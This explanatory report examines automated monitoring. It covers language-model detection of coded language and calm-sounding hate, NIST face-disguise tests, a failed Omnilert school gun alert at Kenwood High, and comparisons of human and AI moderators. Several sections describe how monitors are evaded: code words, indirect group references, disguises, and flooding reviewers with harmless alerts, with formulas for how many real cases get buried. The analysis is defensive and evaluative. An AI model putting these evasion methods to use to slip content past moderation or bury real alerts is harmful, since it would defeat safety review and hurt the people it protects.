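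| Model | English, no catalogue | English, with catalogue | Chinese, no catalogue | Chinese, with catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The catalogue helped every model, although it barely changed Sonnet's English score. Its breadth seems to matter, because two narrower catalogues from earlier research made all three models slightly worse on the English posts. The catalogue also led to more false alarms on individual phrases. With it, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded phrases, up from 48%, but 71% of the phrases it marked were actually coded, down from 79%.

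Older methods did worse than the language models on unfamiliar codes. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on part of the English collection and tested them on posts gathered with different keywords. Both were right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% to 82% for the language models without a catalogue. Always answering "not coded" would have been right 55% of the time. The classifiers had at most 2,000 posts to learn from, so a platform with more data might narrow the gap.

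A coded post may be harmless, so moderation requires more than recognising the code. Firoozfar and colleagues note that vulnerable people also use codes to discuss sensitive subjects without having their posts removed. Treating every code as a violation would penalise them along with actual violators.

Coded language can also be very rare. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps in which writers hid complaints in text that seemed positive or neutral. Of the 5,391 restaurant reviews they read, only 19 (0.35%) contained coded language. They then searched a much larger collection for similar cases and built a test set of 7,744 reviews, of which 900 were coded. The best of five models, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.79.

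That precision would be lower in ordinary traffic. If the scores cover the whole test set, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. In 100,000 ordinary reviews, of which about 350 would be coded, it would find about 277 of the coded ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, for a precision of 8%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the search brought in many uncoded reviews that resembled coded ones. The two annotators almost always agreed on which reviews were coded (kappa 0.99), so most of the model's errors were not matters of opinion.

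### Hostility without hostile words

A writer can argue for excluding a group without using the words that a classifier has learned to treat as shortcuts for detecting hate. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) used a language model to turn each of 4,745 openly or implicitly hateful posts into a calm argument for the same conclusion. It then added two vaguer versions, one replacing the group's name with an indirect reference and the other hiding the hostility behind disclaimers and hints. Twelve classifiers and language models judged all the versions, and three trained annotators checked a sample of the rewritten ones.

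| Version | Flagged, average of 12 systems | Flagged by GPT-5-mini | Annotators could infer hostility | Annotators could identify the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | 91.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Calm argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| Indirect group name | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Disclaimers and hints | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

The systems' performance dropped far more than the annotators' did, but even the annotators could infer hostility in only 64% of the vaguest posts. By their standard, a system that flagged every one of those posts would have been too suspicious. GPT-5-mini's 49.8% looks less poor when compared with 64% than with 100%.

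The test probably overstates how often filters miss such posts. While generating the arguments, the researchers discarded material that failed a safety filter, which favours text that filters accept. They also call the posts "policy-compliant", meaning free of explicit violations such as slurs and threats. Some platforms may permit such posts and would be correct to leave them up. The main test contained no harmless arguments about the same groups, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a more sensitive system would raise.

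Su and colleagues attribute the misses to a failure to follow the implied reasoning. When they added the unstated premise to the vaguest posts, Qwen3-4B flagged 92.4% of them, up from 23.0%. This result supports their explanation less than it appears to, because the added premise may be an open claim that the group harms the community. The model may have reacted to that hostile sentence without connecting it to the rest of the post.

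### Disguised faces and a detector for people

Face recognition has the best official tests of disguise. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes how NIST, the American standards agency, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. Each algorithm had to decide from a photograph whether the person was trying to fool the camera. The tests covered both impersonation, which means trying to pass as another person, and evasion, which means trying not to be recognised. NIST tested 27 of the algorithms on evasion.

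The table gives the best result by any algorithm for each kind of evasion. The second column shows results when the threshold is set so that the algorithm wrongly flags 1% of ordinary photographs, and the third when it is set so that the algorithm misses 1% of disguises.

| Kind of evasion | Misses at 1% false alarms | False alarms at 1% misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 0% | 0% |
| Photograph held up to the camera | 0.9% | 0.6% |
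| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 6% | 5.2% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 5% | 1.4% |
| Six kinds that NIST did not name | 0% to 62% | 0.05% to 19.1% |

The best miss rates for the nine main kinds of disguise average about 12%, but this average means little because people can choose which disguise to use. The best algorithm missed 62% of the hardest kind to detect. To miss only 1% of that kind, an algorithm would have to flag about one in five ordinary photographs. A real system would usually do worse than the table suggests, since different algorithms did best on different disguises.

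The two rows for photographs also show that context helped the algorithms, which did better when they could see the edges of the picture and the hands holding it as well as the face.

NIST named only the disguises that several developers could detect well. It withheld the rest partly to discourage developers from tuning their algorithms to particular attacks. Withholding them also makes it harder for readers to identify the weakest point. Some algorithms made fewer errors on video than on single images. Averaging the scores of four strong algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm for most kinds of evasion.

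These results are from 2023, so newer algorithms may do better. NIST tested cooperative people who faced a fixed camera, so the figures apply more to remote identity checks than to surveillance of a crowd. It did not test depth sensors or systems that ask the person to blink or turn.

In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre tells an anecdote about a system for detecting people. The system came from Squad X, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Its developers trained it on US Marines for a week, then challenged the Marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) recounts that two of them somersaulted for 300 yards, while two others crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly.

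HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* explains that the developers had trained the system to detect people walking. The Marines moved in ways the training had not covered. A human guard would have noticed giggling from inside a box at once, so the disguise worked only because no person was watching. The story is an anecdote about one old system and gives no detection rates, so it is weak evidence about current vision-language models.

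### Provocation and flooding

Provocation makes a monitor flag harmless people, such as users whom an attacker tricks into posting a picture with a banned fingerprint. It can also help real offenders, because an operator who raises the threshold to stop the false alarms will miss more harmful posts. Few published studies measure how often provocation happens, partly because a provoked alarm looks like any other false alarm in a platform's records.

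Flooding reviewers with harmless alerts can hide real cases without changing the monitor. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts a day, 100 of which are real, and reviewers can read 1,000 a day, so they find all 100 real cases. Someone then causes another 1,000 harmless alerts a day. If reviewers cannot tell which alerts to read first, they read half of the 2,000 and find about 50 real cases. The monitor still flags all 100, but about half no longer reach a person in time.

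In general, if *R* of the *A* original alerts are real, the attacker adds *F* harmless ones, and reviewers can read *C* (fewer than the total), the expected number of real cases found is

*R* × *C* / (*A* + *F*).

With 3,000 extra alerts, reviewers find 25 of the 100. Reading alerts in order of arrival doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 extra alerts a day, the backlog grows by the same number, so after ten days a new alert waits ten days for a reader. Hiring enough reviewers to read another 1,000 alerts a day would restore the original result, but creating harmless alerts may cost the attacker much less than reading them costs the operator.

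Sorting can reduce the damage. If reviewers recognise 800 of the extra alerts as part of the flood and discard them together, 1,200 remain, and the reviewers find about 83 real cases. The result is the same if the monitor scores those 800 below everything else. But many review teams already have little spare capacity. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites more than 17,000 alerts a week at a typical company's computer security centre, over half of them false, without any deliberate flooding.

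The best-documented flood targeted people directly. *Operation Overload*, a June 2024 report by the Finnish research organisation CheckFirst, describes a pro-Russian campaign that sent emails and social media mentions to more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, asking them to verify fabricated claims. CheckFirst concluded that the campaign aimed to divert journalists' time, or to provoke fact-checkers into publishing corrections that would spread the claims further. In a June 2025 report, CheckFirst counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024.

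The number of messages does not show how much work they prevented. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* quotes fact-checkers in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. One in Montenegro said that the emails had wasted time but had not disrupted the whole newsroom. The messages were repetitive and always in English, and once fact-checkers had warned one another about the pattern, they could ignore most of them. These are a few people's recollections, but they are plausible, because a flood of messages loses most of its effect when reviewers can discard it in bulk. To prevent that, an attacker has to vary the messages, which takes more work.

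### What disguise costs the sender

A coded message has to get past the monitor and still make sense to its readers. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) expresses this as a trade-off. If *U* is the share of readers who understand a message and *D* is the chance that the monitor detects it, the sender wants to maximise *U* × (1 − *D*).

For example, suppose 90% of readers understand a lightly disguised message and the monitor catches it 80% of the time. On average, 18% of the intended audience will receive and understand it. If a heavier disguise is understood by 60% of readers and caught 30% of the time, the figure rises to 42%. If the disguise is so heavy that only 15% understand it, the figure drops to 14%, even if the monitor catches it just 5% of the time.

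To test this, Fillies and colleagues disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and at five strengths, producing 700 versions. Seven language models tried to classify the statements as misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the original words. The models generally still detected statements with altered spellings. Code words were more effective, but roughly two to four were needed per statement to make a model miss half of them. About one code word was enough to make half of the reconstructions fail. This suggests that much of a general audience would stop understanding the statements before code words reliably defeated the monitor.

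The audience in this experiment was language models, however, and people who already share a code would understand much more. Reconstructing the exact words is also harder than getting the gist. Some apparent misses may have been correct, because a sentence with enough words replaced may no longer make any recognisable claim. Su and colleagues provide some evidence from people. Their annotators could identify the target group in nearly all of the calm arguments, but in only 68% of the vaguest posts.

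Coded language is therefore harder to use for reaching strangers than for communicating within a small group. A drug dealer needs only a few customers to recognise a code, while someone spreading a false rumour needs thousands. Once a code becomes widely known, moderators can learn it too and add it to a prompt or label examples for retraining. But they have to notice it first, and a disguise that gives a post a very low score also keeps it out of the review queue. Auditing a random sample of passed posts would expose some of these misses, but at a natural rate like the 0.35% in the restaurant reviews, reviewers would read nearly 300 posts for each coded one they found.

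## What happens when a school security system takes an ordinary object for a gun?

An ordinary object can set off a monitor even when nobody has disguised anything. On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert that a student might be holding a gun. The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos while waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. School staff recognised the mistake within two minutes, but police still came, drew their guns and handcuffed him.

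### From a video frame to a police call

Visual gun detection runs on a school's existing security cameras. Kenwood's system, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches video frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner. In the usual method, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the software labels each object in a frame, for example as a dog, a person or a possible gun, and sends frames that seem to show guns to a person to check.

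*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how Omnilert handles a possible gun detection. Detections that reach a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff. If they pass an alert on, the school district receives video, an enlarged image of the suspected weapon and the alert's current status. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and only a validated alert is supposed to lead to a call to the police. Other systems use a shorter process, in which the vendor's reviewers validate the image and the software then alerts local police automatically. Undark reports that this is said to take less than five seconds.

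Most detections never reach the police. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the Kenwood incident, found that Omnilert's monitoring service dismissed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Together, these rates mean that fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects warranted police attention. Guns are so rare in schools that, by the base-rate calculation, even a good detector would produce roughly similar figures. Matthews cautions that the other alerts were not all mistakes, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

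### Why a small object in a hand is ambiguous

A security camera spreads a fixed number of pixels over a wide scene, so a distant object gets very few of them. Suppose that a camera records *N* pixels across and has a viewing angle of θ. An object of length *L*, seen side-on at a distance *D*, then covers about

*L* × *N* / (2*D* × tan(θ/2)) pixels.

A camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide shows an 18-centimetre pistol 15 metres away as about 12 pixels long. If a hand hides all but 5 centimetres of it, about 3 pixels remain, roughly what the corner of a phone, a wallet or a bag of chips would cover. At 5 metres the visible part would cover about 10 pixels, which still leaves little detail to show a barrel or a trigger guard. Poor light and motion blur remove more detail, and a dark object can merge with the shadow between the fingers.

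When the object itself shows so little, the detector has to rely more on its surroundings, such as the angle of the wrist or a glint of light. The inspector general's findings at Kenwood fit this. Allen was holding something that extended slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. The report concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of his hand and had not identified the bag itself as a threat. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* quotes a somewhat different explanation from Omnilert, which blamed the unusual lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. The two accounts overlap, since Matthews lists the object's reflective properties among the inspector general's findings. If the hand mattered most, many other small objects could have caused the same alert.

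Allen and his friends later sued, alleging that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. A score that high may have been unusual, but if it was typical of the alerts that reached the district, the software's scores were far too high, since fewer than 1 in 100 of those alerts required the police.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

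| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and an official from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct. |
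| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal made her report. Under the district's rules, the central safety office, not the principal, decides whether to call the police. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed.

She received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the inspector general's report, zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and learned from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

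The alert also lost information at each step. It began as an uncertain match between some pixels and a gun, but it reached the first officer as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Three officials, one of them from the police department, had already rejected the alert, but the report left this out.

The district's timeline shows that the review was quick but its result did not reach the people who acted. Ray and Boitey (2026), in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, instead write that the principal called the police before anyone had dismissed the alert. If that were right, a faster review might have prevented the police response.

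### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's office had received complaints that the software was ineffective and that it singled out students of colour. In a November 2025 report, the office found no bias because, it said, the software does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. ZeroEyes, a rival company, told Undark that its platform carries no risk of racial bias because it does not use facial recognition.

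This reasoning is weaker than a direct test. A detector with no information about race could still make more errors with some students than with others, for example if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin. Checking this would require comparing false-alarm rates across groups of students. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white. Examining the software would not answer his question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

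The report was more critical of the district's training and procedures. District staff said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they could not produce attendance records, so the investigators could not confirm it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another finding, that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, which can create dangerous situations.

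The inspector general recommended that the district train executive staff and police twice a year and reconsider how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained its administrators.

### The students' lawsuit

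On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. None of their allegations has yet been tested in court. According to the complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. After they found no weapon, one officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem".

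*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) supports part of this account with stills from police body cameras that show officers confronting the group. It also quotes the complaint's central charge, that the district used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a protocol, since its safety staff followed one when they cancelled the alert. It is harder to say whether that protocol was adequate once someone outside the safety office made a phone call.

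The complaint also alleges that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false. That goes further than the inspector general's finding, which was about how many alerts required the police. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

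### Separating the detector's error from the human ones

The software made the original error when it scored a hand and a bag as a likely gun. Any threshold low enough to catch a partly hidden pistol will produce some false alarms on images this ambiguous.

Omnilert's reviewer then forwarded the alert. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the organisation representing the students, treats this as a failure to notice the software's mistake. Omnilert said in a statement to CNN, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the process "functioned as intended" because it led to rapid human verification. The disagreement is partly about what the reviewer's job is. Forwarding a doubtful image was correct if the reviewer should forward anything that could be a gun, but if only probable guns should be forwarded, it was a mistake, which the district's staff corrected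 within two minutes. The more permissive standard has a drawback, because people tend to trust an alert that has already passed a check.

Neither error would have brought armed officers to the school if the cancellation had held. The failed handover did that, and the number of alerts made such a failure more likely. Suppose that a district cancels *n* alerts and that each has a small chance *h* of reaching the police anyway. The chance that this happens at least once is

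1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If police still respond to 1 in every 2,000 cancelled alerts, a district that cancels 2,000 alerts has a 63% chance of at least one unnecessary response. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. A procedure that works 99.95% of the time is therefore not reliable enough when staff must cancel almost every alert.

The same reasoning supports the recommendation to notify fewer people. If each of 15 recipients were equally likely to act on a cancelled alert, cutting the list to 5 would reduce the risk by about two-thirds. But fewer people would immediately know about a real gun.

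### The clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "Code Red" lockdown after a weapon detector mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School*, a short summary written by software, attributes the lockdown to the detector alone, but a person reportedly reviewed the image as well. If so, the reviewer failed to catch the mistake, unlike at Kenwood, where district staff cancelled the alert but the cancellation was missed.

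Unlike a bag of chips, a clarinet is long, dark and narrow, so a sharper picture might not have helped much if the student was holding it like a rifle. The facts that would have helped, such as whether the student played in the school band, were not in the picture. Someone at the school could have supplied them more easily than a reviewer in a distant operations centre.

### Wi-Fi sensors in Pennsylvania

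Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried to detect weapons with Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes the trial of Wi-AI, a system from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measured how people and the things they carried changed the path of the signals, and software checked the measurements for patterns associated with weapons, including concealed ones that a camera could not show.

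The objects that caused confusion varied with the sensor. Wi-AI had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, none of which looks much like a gun on camera. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI its main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the result was "not near 95%".

Even 95% accuracy might not have been enough. If it meant the system wrongly flagged 5% of unarmed people, a school with 1,000 students would have about 50 false alarms every morning. Staff would have to search all 50, and after a few weeks of finding water bottles they might search less carefully.

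CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed environmental conditions for affecting the system's reliability and said that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment. This worked in the school's favour, because it learned about the false alarms during a trial, kept using its existing walk-through detectors and will get its money back. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reported in September that the district was spending $121,000 from a federal grant to put those walk-through detectors, called OpenGate, in all five of its elementary schools.

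### The missed gun in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then shot himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running at the school but raised no alert. The company told Undark that the gunman had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running the software.

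On that account, the software never received an image of the gun, so the failure did not come from misreading an ambiguous image. Neither a better detector nor a lower threshold would have helped. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on gun detection on every eligible camera where possible. This would improve coverage but also produce more false alarms, because each extra camera gives the software more harmless objects to misidentify.

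In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much its software depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on that claim.

The gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. At Kenwood, the district's staff needed one to two minutes to check an alert. If the Antioch system had detected the gun as he began to fire, a check that long would have ended after the last shot. Visual detection can prevent a shooting only if the gun is visible for some time beforehand or the school acts before anyone has checked the image. Acting without a check would turn many more false alarms into lockdowns.

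Nashville's school district later installed a "similar system" in all its schools, and by March 2026 the system had found at least six guns, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* This is evidence that weapon detectors can find guns in schools, but it may not be evidence for cameras. Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, reports that on 6 March an AI detector in Nashville identified a loaded handgun inside a student's backpack. A system that searches video for visible guns could not have done that, so the find probably came from a walk-through scanner. The count doesn't show how many guns the detectors missed or how many harmless bags they flagged.

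### The evidence on accuracy

Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detectors work in schools or anywhere else. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that detection algorithms work well in laboratory tests, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in practice. A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil screened about 10,500 papers in 2024 and found only 13 on computer vision for weapon detection in schools and other public places. No American federal agency tracks the use of these systems, according to Blad, but a survey cited by SecurityInfoWatch suggests that about a quarter of school districts now use AI to monitor cameras for weapons or fights.

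The inspector general's figures are unusually valuable because they come from an outside investigator and cover two years of ordinary use. But like the records of alerts about students' messages in Lawrence, Kansas, they don't measure recall.

The counts that vendors have published are not enough to judge how accurate their systems are. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its software, which measures sales. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, a total that includes fake ones. A school would also need to know how many visible guns the system missed, how many harmless objects it flagged per camera, and how often its reviewers forwarded a mistaken alert. The companies have not released these figures.

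The Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners, of misrepresenting how reliably they detect weapons. In one case, a student in Utica, New York, had carried a hunting knife through the scanners in his backpack and later stabbed a classmate. Under a 2024 settlement, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about its products, and it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Blad reports that only 5 of the 65 districts given that option asked to cancel, so most customers were either satisfied with the scanners or had no better alternative ready.

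Ray and Boitey want vendors to provide error rates and results from outside testers before a school adopts a system. Recall for visible guns would not be hard to estimate. Testers could carry replicas past a school's cameras at different distances and in different light, with the replicas sometimes partly covered. If the system detected 90 out of 100 replicas, its true recall under those conditions would probably be between 83% and 94%. To measure false alarms, testers would need only a few weeks of ordinary footage and someone to check every alert.

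### Why districts keep the systems

A year after the incident at Kenwood, and two days after the students sued, TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported that the district still supported Omnilert. The district describes it as one layer of security alongside safety staff, police officers, secure entrances and walk-through detectors. Julian Jones, the county councilman who had called for a review of the incident, said officials showed him examples in which the system had helped prevent bad outcomes. Those examples are not public, so it is hard to know how serious the situations were or whether staff would have noticed them anyway.

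Supporters also point out that the realistic alternative to software is usually no monitoring at all. Guy Bliesner, a school security analyst for the state of Idaho, told SecurityInfoWatch that schools do not have people watching banks of screens. He compared false gun alerts to false fire alarms, which schools put up with because a real fire is so dangerous. The comparison works well for an alert that a safety officer dismisses from a desk, but badly for Kenwood, because a false fire alarm does not bring armed officers who expect to confront a gunman.

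The case for a sensitive detector therefore depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If each one takes a minute or two of a trained person's time, a district can reasonably accept hundreds of them for a better chance of finding one gun. Even 5,000 alerts over two years would average only about seven a day across Baltimore County's 165 schools. But this reasoning holds only if nobody acts on an alert after it has been cancelled.

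A security official in a neighbouring district that also uses Omnilert said his programme had never had a false alarm as serious as the one at Kenwood. He credited sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals. This sensible precaution would have removed the step that failed at Kenwood, but the district's record is weak evidence that it works. Such incidents are so rare that a district could easily go several years without one by luck. Baltimore County had received thousands of alerts before Kenwood. The AI Incident Database lists one other reported false alert from Omnilert, at Parkville High, which led the school to move students but apparently did not lead to a confrontation with police.

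Baltimore County's response relied mainly on training. It promised annual reminders about what the alerts mean and told administrators to contact the safety office directly if they had concerns. Training may help, but a principal must still remember the procedure while looking at what seems to be a picture of a student with a gun. The Lawyers' Committee proposes changes that depend less on memory. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would know when a call had started with an AI alert.

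The committee would also require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This is risky because reviewers can be wrong too, and a principal who can see a gun that they have dismissed should not need their permission to call the police. Checking an alert's status before dispatch would have exposed the mistake at Kenwood while leaving principals free to make that call.

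## Do trained reviewers still judge hard cases better than AI?

At Kenwood, trained staff recognized the software's mistake within two minutes. But the incident doesn't show how often people make mistakes themselves. Measuring that requires a test in which people and machines judge the same material.

Tests comparing trained reviewers with AI have had mixed results. In 2025, professional reviewers clearly outperformed six AI models at classifying videos. In 2026, Meta said its newest systems made fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but gave few details. On Reddit comments that divided human moderators, the best model tested predicted the final decision little better than chance, but the moderators' own first decisions predicted it no better. Many comparisons also favour people because people supply the answers that count as correct.

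### Professional reviewers and videos

In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues tested models on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from videos the advertiser considers unsuitable. They work for Zefr, a company that sells this service. Their 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and only about a third were in English. Each of three subjects had 500 videos: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which advertisers such as alcohol brands need to avoid.

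Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video and decided whether it contained the subject. The models received the title, description, thumbnail and transcript, along with the video or still frames from it. They answered yes-or-no questions such as "does the video feature alcohol?", and a single "yes" flagged the video.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all videos |
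|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The F1 scores understate the gap between the models and the reviewers. More than half of the videos contained the subject, so a system that flagged every video would have scored 0.71. Based on calculations from the published scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the videos that did not contain the subject, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but missed 36% of the videos about death, injury and military conflict, while the reviewers missed 4%.

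Some of the models' errors came from misleading words. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video titled "grass dealer", which was about a lawn care company. But one reviewer passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that every model correctly flagged. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the drug-related and children's videos than the reviewers did.

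The reviewers cost about 39 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but only 2.3 times as much as GPT-4o, which was no more accurate. The savings from automation therefore depended heavily on which model a company chose.

The reviewers' score of 0.98 needs more caution than the models' scores. Zefr's reviewers produced the labels, and a senior colleague measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their work. The paper does not give the sample's size, and someone who checks a colleague's verdict may let a doubtful one stand. The models are also several generations old. ModerationBench tested much newer ones but did not compare them with a separate group of human reviewers.

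This comparison is the closest in this section to camera monitoring because the pictures affected the results. On death, injury and military conflict, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.79 from text alone and 0.91 with the video. GPT-4o scored 0.77 from text alone and 0.76 with still frames. But a reviewer watching a one-minute clip has an easier job than an operator watching dozens of live cameras.

The French trial and the records from Baltimore County do not fill that gap, because in both cases people only judged alarms the software had raised. A fair test would have operators watch the same footage as the software, with the alarms switched off, and would then count what each missed.

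### Disputes between Reddit moderators

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and some communities publish a log of every moderation decision. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studies five years of logs from 24 subreddits, most of which discuss politics or other controversial subjects. The logs record 4.3 million approvals and removals, 44% of them by bots, and end in November 2022, before moderators could have started using ChatGPT.

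The researchers counted a case as disputed when at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases accounted for 578,000 actions, or 13.5% of the total. The paper describes this as one in seven cases, which is too high because each disputed case involves at least two actions. The 578,000 actions therefore came from at most 289,000 cases, or about 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs.

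In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last. In about four in five of all disputes, the bot had removed a comment and the person restored it. Many of the bots were keyword filters, the oldest kind of monitor. One enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", and it removed a comment containing "entrenched". The 87% therefore mostly shows how people correct keyword filters, not LLMs. It is also not an error rate, because the log records a wrongful removal as undisputed if nobody reviews it.

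Only 8% of disputes began and ended with a person. (Alipour and colleagues also report that people alone were involved in 54% of disputed cases, which is impossible if 87% began with a bot. The 54% is probably the share of actions that people took in disputed cases.) When one person reversed another's decision, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference in a group where some people had served for years, and senior moderators may make the final decision because of their rank.

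#### Pointwise V-information

To measure how hard each case was, the researchers used pointwise V-information (PVI). It measures how much the text of a comment helps a model predict the final decision. The formula is

PVI = log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y*),

where *x* is the text and *y* is the decision that the moderators finally reached. The first probability is the one that a trained model gives to that decision when it has the text, and the second is the one it gives without the text. The V stands for the family of models used.

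Suppose approvals and removals are equally common, so *p*(*y*) is 0.5. If the text raises the probability of the actual decision to 0.8, the PVI is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the text makes no difference, the PVI is 0. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, the PVI is about −1.32 bits, meaning the text moved the model towards the wrong answer.

The researchers then asked six language models to decide 24,000 cases. Half the cases were disputed, and half ended in removal. Each model received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, but not the surrounding conversation. The table shows results for Llama 70B, the best of the six. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals, and guessing would score about 0.5.

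| Type of case | Text difficulty (PVI) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People only, no dispute | Baseline | 0.61 |
| Dispute, person corrected a bot | Easier than baseline | 0.59 |
| Dispute between people | Harder than baseline | 0.51 |
| Bot involved, no dispute | Harder than baseline | 0.51 |

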